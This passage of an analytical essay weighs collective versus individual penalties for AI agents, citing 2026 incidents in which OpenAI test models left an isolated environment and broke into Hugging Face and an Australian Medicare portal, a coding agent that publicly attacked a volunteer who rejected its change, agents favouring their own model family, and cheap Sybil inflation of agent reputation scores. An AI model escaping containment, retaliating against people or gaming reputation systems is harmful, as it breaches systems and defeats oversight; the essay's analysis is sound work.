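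The punishment may not have been necessary. In *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues had 1,556 people play the same kind of game. Some faced no penalty. Others would all lose money if dishonesty in their group passed a threshold, though the loss was too small to outweigh what one person could gain by lying. The rest faced no penalty but received a message that dishonesty should not exceed that threshold. The threat reduced lying, but the message alone reduced it more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a penalty can lead people to calculate what they could gain or lose, which weakens the effect of the norm.

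In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski compared collective penalties with individual ones. He put 108 students into groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every group member. A computer had a one in three chance of checking the contributions. If it found a player who had put in 10 tokens or fewer, it fined either that player or every group member 7 tokens. In half of the conditions, players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings. The table shows the average contribution.

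| Whom the computer fined | Players could not penalise one another | Players could penalise one another |
|---|---|---|
| Only the low contributor | 8.20 | 11.35 |
| The whole group | 8.06 | 10.03 |

When players could penalise one another, they contributed less if the computer fined all three of them than if it fined only one. Without peer penalties, fining one player or all three made no clear difference. The first result is the opposite of what we would expect if sharing a penalty made group members police one another better. Most participants rated collective fines as unfair, which Chapkovski thinks explains the result.

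The evidence against collective fines is weaker than it looks. A regression that accounted for each person's repeated choices found no clear effect of collective fines across the whole experiment. The fine was also too small to deter a selfish player under either rule. A player lost 5.5 tokens by contributing the 11 needed to avoid the fine, while the expected fine was only about 2.3 tokens. The computer also identified low contributors for free, so the experiment did not test the advantage that Levinson says groups have in finding offenders.

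Other experiments give mixed results. Chapkovski describes one by Dickson in which one player could punish the whole group. Cooperation rose slightly and briefly when that player's interests matched the group's, but collective punishment reduced it when their interests conflicted. In another, by Fatas and colleagues, the experimenters excluded a random member whenever a group contributed too little. Participants thought this was unfair but cooperated significantly more.

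These results suggest that collective punishment can be better than no punishment when offenders are anonymous, but they give no reason to prefer it when individual penalties are possible. All the participants were people, and most had no power over the others' conduct, so the experiments are weaker evidence about how a developer would respond.

### Three kinds of failure

A penalty on a whole model family is unfair when the people it affects had no control over the conduct and there is no evidence to justify it as a precaution. Control matters because a penalty can only deter or fairly punish conduct that somebody could have prevented. If there is strong evidence for predicting further misconduct, restricting people who had no control can still be a reasonable precaution, but the restriction should be as narrow and short as the evidence allows.

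Suppose a fault in a model's weights makes its agents leak confidential data when a document has an unusual format. The developer trained the weights, so penalizing the developer is not collective punishment, though a mild penalty may be enough if the developer tested the model carefully. Every agent running on that version very likely has the same fault, so a marketplace could reasonably suspend all of them until the developer fixes it, even though their operators are blameless.

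Suspending the rest of the family would require more evidence. The marketplace could test another version from the family on 100 documents in the same format. If that version leaked nothing, its failure rate on such documents would very probably be below 3 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm a leak could do, but excluding the version simply because of its name would be hard to justify.

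Now suppose a malicious operator tells its agent to steal the data. The operator had control, and its instructions are little evidence of how agents working for other companies will behave. The right response is to exclude the operator and all its agents. The developer might share the blame if its model is unusually easy to misuse. If competing models refuse the same instructions 95 percent of the time and this one refuses only 10 percent, the developer could probably have done more, and other malicious operators are likely to choose the same model. Honest operators still can't control how easy the model is to misuse or who misuses it.

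In a misconfigured test, an agent reaches real systems because the people running the test failed to isolate it. They controlled the test environment, whoever trained the model. The incident is good evidence about other tests with the same set-up, but weaker evidence about customers' agents, especially if the testers had removed safeguards that those agents still have. The model could still be harmful, because an agent that gets around a barrier in a test has shown that it can do so, and perhaps that it will when a barrier blocks its task. Developers and outside researchers can check this by repeating the test in a properly isolated environment with the usual safeguards in place.

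### What happened after the 2026 incidents

Several incidents in 2026 combined these kinds of failure. In July, models that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the week before without knowing which model was responsible, so it could not yet have penalised the right family. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Cyber Daily, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made all of them less likely to refuse cyber tasks.

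OpenAI's first response was to pause the use of its most advanced models in every research system where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload before letting it restart. It also stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one of those large runs restarted on August 28, after OpenAI set new safety requirements.

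According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra, a more capable model, and to other cyber-related work. It did so because it thought Astra models might reach a critical level of cyber capability. These restrictions score well on both tests, because OpenAI controlled the work it paused, and the paused runs shared the access to code or the internet that had made the incident possible. However, OpenAI was restricting itself, and it had an interest in keeping the restrictions from affecting its customers.

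An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June while researching public spending on medicine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent that lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. The incident therefore gave Australian agencies a reason to question OpenAI's testing practices, but much less reason to suspect an agent that an Australian company had bought from OpenAI.

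Australia directed its response at the developer and at its own systems. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that it set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and that the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the prime minister warned of legal consequences. OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian taskforce, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, which would also apply to other developers.

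The Australian case supports Levinson's point that insiders are better placed to find an offender. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of its own records, while the government's systems missed it. But OpenAI did not notify the government until September 10, 84 days after the breach and about a month after its security team recorded the incident. A government could reasonably penalise that month's delay, over which OpenAI had full control. A heavy penalty for every self-reported breach, however, might discourage developers from looking for breaches or disclosing them.

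*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes similar incidents involving United States government sites. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. This account is second-hand, but if it is correct, two developers failed to contain their agents within a few months. That would point more to a weakness in how the industry runs its tests than to a fault in one model family.

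The table sorts the main responses by what they restricted or targeted.

| Response | Unit affected |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused research runs with access to code or the internet | A class of runs |
| OpenAI reviewed workloads before restarting them | Each run |
| OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and cyber work | A model line and a type of work |
| Australia investigated and warned of legal consequences | The developer |
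| Australia planned an AI safety law | The industry |

None of these responses blocked every agent of one developer. Amazon came closer, but for commercial reasons. Digiday reported that Amazon had added several OpenAI crawlers, including those for model training, web browsing and search, to the list of bots it tells to stay off its site. It wanted to keep out AI agents that might copy product pages, monitor prices or try to buy things. Amazon did not have to show that any of these bots had misbehaved, and its list may shut out shoppers who want ChatGPT to compare prices as well as crawlers that collect training data.

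## At which level should an AI agent's record be kept?

Amazon can list OpenAI's crawlers because they use the same names from one visit to the next. Records of individual AI agents are the fairest kind, but an instance may last for only one session, and its operator can often start another under a new identity for almost nothing. The instance that refused last week may no longer exist by the time the shipping company marks it down. The names of model families and developers last for years, but they cover agents that behave very differently, so a bad record at those levels leaves the importer without its customs code.

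### When does it pay to abandon a name?

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model when an agent gains by cheating its customers and starting again. An agent with a better and longer record attracts more business. Customers entrust it with value v each round, where 1 is the most that any agent can attract. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of value. A cheat takes a share θ of that round's v, pays a restart cost κ, and returns under a new name that attracts only v₀. Each round counts for β times as much as the one before.

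The condition is simplest when reputations change so slowly that an agent's business stays practically constant. Honesty is then worth fv/(1 − β) in total, and abandoning the name pays if

θv − κ + βfv₀/(1 − β) > fv/(1 − β).

The left side is the amount stolen, minus the restart cost, plus the fees from honest work under the new name. If cheating is also profitable for newcomers, the agent can cheat every round, and the last term on the left becomes β(θv₀ − κ)/(1 − β).

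Gatta and colleagues' standard values are θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κ = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01. If β is 0.9, an agent with a fifth of the maximum business gets 0.12 by staying honest and about 0.10 by cheating. An agent with the maximum gets 0.60 by staying honest and 0.66 by cheating. Cheating becomes the more profitable choice when v reaches about 0.45, so in this case customers are most at risk from the agents with the best reputations, because those agents can steal the most.

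More patience reverses this. The future fees on one unit of business are worth f/(1 − β), which is 0.6 when β is 0.9 and 1.2 when β is 0.95. At 0.95, they exceed the 0.7 that a cheat can take, so no agent gains by cheating.

That result assumes the new name never recovers. If it instead regains the maximum business after ten rounds, and β is 0.95, an agent at the top gets about 1.34 by cheating once and 1.20 by staying honest. Cheating yields more as long as recovery takes no more than 14 rounds. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and found that the simple condition is accurate when reputations change very slowly and less accurate as they change faster.

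With the same numbers, a record that ends with the instance does little to deter theft. If an operator plans to shut an instance down after ten more rounds, honest work will earn at most 0.6 in fees, while a single theft could bring in 0.7.

One remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. When β is 0.9, a deposit equal to 10 percent of each round's business makes honesty the better choice at every level of reputation, even if locking up the money costs the agent 3 percent of the deposit per round. However, in the model, honest agents put less effort into quality as the deposit grows, because locking up more money makes extra business less profitable.

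### What happened when names were cheap

Individual records can work very badly when anyone can create identities, as they do in ERC-8004, a protocol for publishing agents' identities and their customers' feedback on a blockchain. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every ERC-8004 registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to May 13, covering 173,473 agents and 155,300 pieces of feedback.

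| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once it is gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
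| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flags mark suspected Sybils, which are multiple identities controlled by one party. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source doesn't prove manipulation, because unrelated people could receive their first funds from the same place. But in the largest of these clusters, reviewers also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same tags, which looks more like automation than independent customers.

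Raising a score is cheap because the registry's summary is a plain average, and a new rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. If an agent has four ratings that average 80, four more ratings of 100 bring the average to 90. A single rating of 130 has the same effect, since the registry accepts numbers far outside the usual scale. Most agents have so few ratings that one rating of 100 is enough. An out-of-range rating can also ruin a good agent's score. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

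Xiong and colleagues could trace $0.70 in payments to the median agent on the Base blockchain, about 259 times the cost of changing the agent's score. The protocol forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and at least 98.7 percent of the feedback on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

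Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, tying feedback to real transactions, and limiting the influence of each person or organisation instead of each account. The protocol's designers left it to outside services to filter feedback, so the study shows that relying on the raw scores is dangerous, but it doesn't rule out a better service built on them.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, report that blockchain markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. In their design, each agent sets a limit on how much it trusts another instead of relying on public scores, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the payer to the recipient. If honest agents extend limits of 10 to each of two accounts that a fraudster controls, they can have at most 20 at risk with the fraudster at any one time, however many false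 identities the fraudster connects to those accounts. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. But a newcomer has no chain to anyone, so a new seller must first pay a fee to a trusted member of the network.

### Recording an agent's parts separately

A lasting name for each agent wouldn't be enough, because several parties shape what one agent does. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, propose a reputation system for people and AI agents that contribute code to open-source software, where volunteers must decide whether to accept work from strangers. They argue that the system should distinguish at least the model family, the deployed version, the software wrapped around the model, and the operator. Otherwise, they warn, it may penalize a trustworthy operator for a risky wrapper that somebody else made, or treat successive versions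 of a fast-changing agent as one stable contributor.

Suppose the importer runs ten agents and adds another company's memory tool to two of them. Those two leak customer data and the other eight don't. A single record for the importer shows two leaks among ten agents, which makes the importer look careless. If each entry also names the surrounding software, an observer can check other companies that use the same tool. If their agents also leak, the tool is the likely cause. The importer still chose the tool, and would deserve blame if it kept using the tool after the fault became public.

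Records like these need reliable information about what an agent runs on. Kalu and colleagues suggest signed statements of a model's origin and tests that identify a model from its outputs. These measures could also stop a bad agent from returning under a slightly different name. The proposal is a plan for research, and nobody has yet shown that the resulting scores predict security problems.

A revised version of the paper describes an incident from February 2026 that illustrates why the operator matters too. A coding agent submitted a poor change to an open-source project, and after a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Other projects would want to know whether the model tends to retaliate or whether somebody set up this agent to do so.

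### Tying agents to someone accountable

Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's identity on a protocol from its economic identity, meaning the person or organisation that gains from what the agent does. ERC-8004 supplies only the protocol identity. Even the account that receives an agent's registration may not belong to the agent's operator. For example, one account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 to other addresses.

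*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding together a fingerprint of the agent's model, a profile of its normal behaviour, a cryptographic key that proves its identity, and a signed, time-limited authorisation from a responsible human. A key alone would not reveal that an operator had built up a good reputation with one model and then secretly switched to another. The behaviour profile gives others a reason to check if the agent's conduct stops matching it. The paper's formal proofs depend on its assumptions, and real agents may be harder to profile because their behaviour changes with the task and the prompt.

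In Gatta and colleagues' condition, accountability works by raising κ, the cost of starting again. In the example with β = 0.9, an agent with the maximum business gains by cheating when κ is 0.05, but does better by being honest once κ exceeds about 0.105, roughly a tenth of the business it handles in one round. Starting again might easily cost an operator that much if it had to register a new company, pass identity checks and find new customers, but not if it needed only a new account.

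Publicly naming the person responsible for each agent could expose people who have done nothing wrong. A registry could instead verify who is behind each agent and disclose only whether two agents share an operator. That would be enough to link a bad record to a new name, and a court could still obtain the operator's identity.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. It separates systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can log every instance in its own fleet, and a marketplace can require verified operators for entry, but nobody can impose either measure on the open internet.

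### The levels compared

| Level | What a record there predicts | Whose conduct it can change | Who suffers wrongly | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | What the same copy will do later in its session | The user's and operator's, while the instance lasts | Almost nobody | Close it and open another |
| Surrounding software | Faults in shared tools, memory or permissions | The supplier's, and that of operators choosing software | Operators who use it safely | Repackage it under a new name |
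| Model version | Faults and tendencies in the weights | The developer's | Operators whose instructions prevent the problem | Misreport the version, or release a near copy |
| Model family | Conduct that successive versions share, which varies by family | The developer's | Users of versions without the fault | Launch a new brand |
| Developer | Training, testing and safety policies | The developer's | Users of its sound models | License the model to another company |
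| Operator | Instructions, choice of tools and supervision | The operator's | Customers who use its agents properly | Form a new company or open a new account |

The operator is the best default level for recording acts that depend on instructions, such as refusing to help strangers. An operator keeps its name longer than any one agent instance runs, and it can change the instructions as soon as it learns of a complaint. A penalty on the operator is therefore more likely to pass the fairness tests of control and evidence than a penalty on the model family. The exception is an operator such as OpenAI, whose ChatGPT agent uses one name for requests from many unrelated users.

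A fault in the weights will appear under many operators, so the model version is the better level for recording it. Family and developer records are useful mainly when a version is too new to have its own record. One system can serve every level if each entry names the operator, version and surrounding software, because anyone can then sort the same entries by the level they need.

### Starting from the category and moving to the individual

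A judge doesn't have to choose one level and ignore the rest. It can start with the category's record and give the agent's own record more weight as it grows. The beta-distribution formula for judging a model version also works one level down:

expected failure rate = (K × category's rate + agent's own failures) / (K + agent's own requests).

K is the number of requests at which the agent's own record gets the same weight as the category's. It should be small if agents in the category differ widely and large if they behave similarly.

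Suppose agents on the importer's model refuse or fail 6 percent of requests, and the shipping company's limit is still about 4.8 percent. The table shows how many requests in a row the importer's agent must handle successfully before its expected rate falls below that limit.

| K | Successful requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 261 |

Under this method, the importer's agent starts at 6 percent, so a strict judge would refuse it from the beginning and never see the successes that would clear it. Kalu and colleagues recommend responding to a short history with extra checks instead of rejection, and treating missing information as unknown rather than bad. The shipping company could begin with requests where a failure would do little harm, such as customs codes.

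Generosity to newcomers also helps cheats who return under new names. In Gatta and colleagues' simplified case with β = 0.95, a top-rated agent stays honest when a new name would attract 1 percent as much business. Above about 11 percent, it would do better to steal from its customers and return under a new name, round after round. A model family with an excellent reputation could start its newest agents well above that level. The judge can safely be generous only if restarting under a new name is hard, which is another reason to verify operators.

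A long record of small successes is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when the stakes are large. Kalu and colleagues cite the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The attacker spent a long time making harmless contributions, became a co-maintainer, and then inserted a backdoor, which came to light in March 2024. To guard against this, a judge could count only past requests of similar value, or gradually raise the limit on what it entrusts to an agent.

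The first estimate for an agent can combine the records of more than one category. Suppose the average agent in a marketplace fails on 3 percent of requests. If agents on one version fail twice as often as average and one operator's agents fail half as often, a reasonable first estimate for that operator's agent on that version is 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 percent. This assumes that version and operator affect the failure rate independently, which they may not. Gringras found that the same surrounding software made one model worse and another better, so the record of the exact combination should replace the estimate once it is long enough.

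### Should agents see the labels?

A system can record an agent's model without showing it to every other agent. Del Giudice and colleagues, whose agents split into factions when they saw model family names, advise designers to show agents only what bears on the task, such as a peer's capabilities. The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, would keep a record of each agent's provider for assigning work, tracing faults and holding someone accountable. In their games, agents shown true names used 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per successful run, so following the advice could also save money.

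In those games, agents had no reason to consider which model a peer ran on. In real work, the model's name is sometimes useful, and agents that can't see it may trust a peer with a known fault. The orchestrator can prevent most of this harm by using the information on the agents' behalf. If one model version makes mistakes in currency conversion, the orchestrator can send conversions elsewhere or tell the other agents to check a particular peer's figures, without revealing which model that peer runs on.

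Removing group labels from the current message may not be enough. In Chen's experiment, when the log had shown each group favouring itself, many of the newer OpenAI models gave points only to their own group, even when the current choice hid the group labels. The agents still had names, and the log showed which group each name belonged to. An orchestrator would therefore also have to remove model-family names from shared logs. It could keep each agent's individual record so that agents could still reward a helpful peer.

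Hiding labels also gives a lot of power to whoever runs the orchestrator. A marketplace that sells its own agents could send them the best work, and the other agents would have no way to notice. Operators could reasonably ask for an outside audit of how the orchestrator uses the records and a chance to correct entries about their own agents.

Within one company or marketplace, the advice is sound for teams that share a goal, the setting Del Giudice and colleagues tested. It doesn't help the shipping agent, which meets the importer's agent on the open internet with no orchestrator between them. The shipping agent has to judge from what the message contains, and for a customs code, a verified operator's name would probably be a better guide than the model's name.
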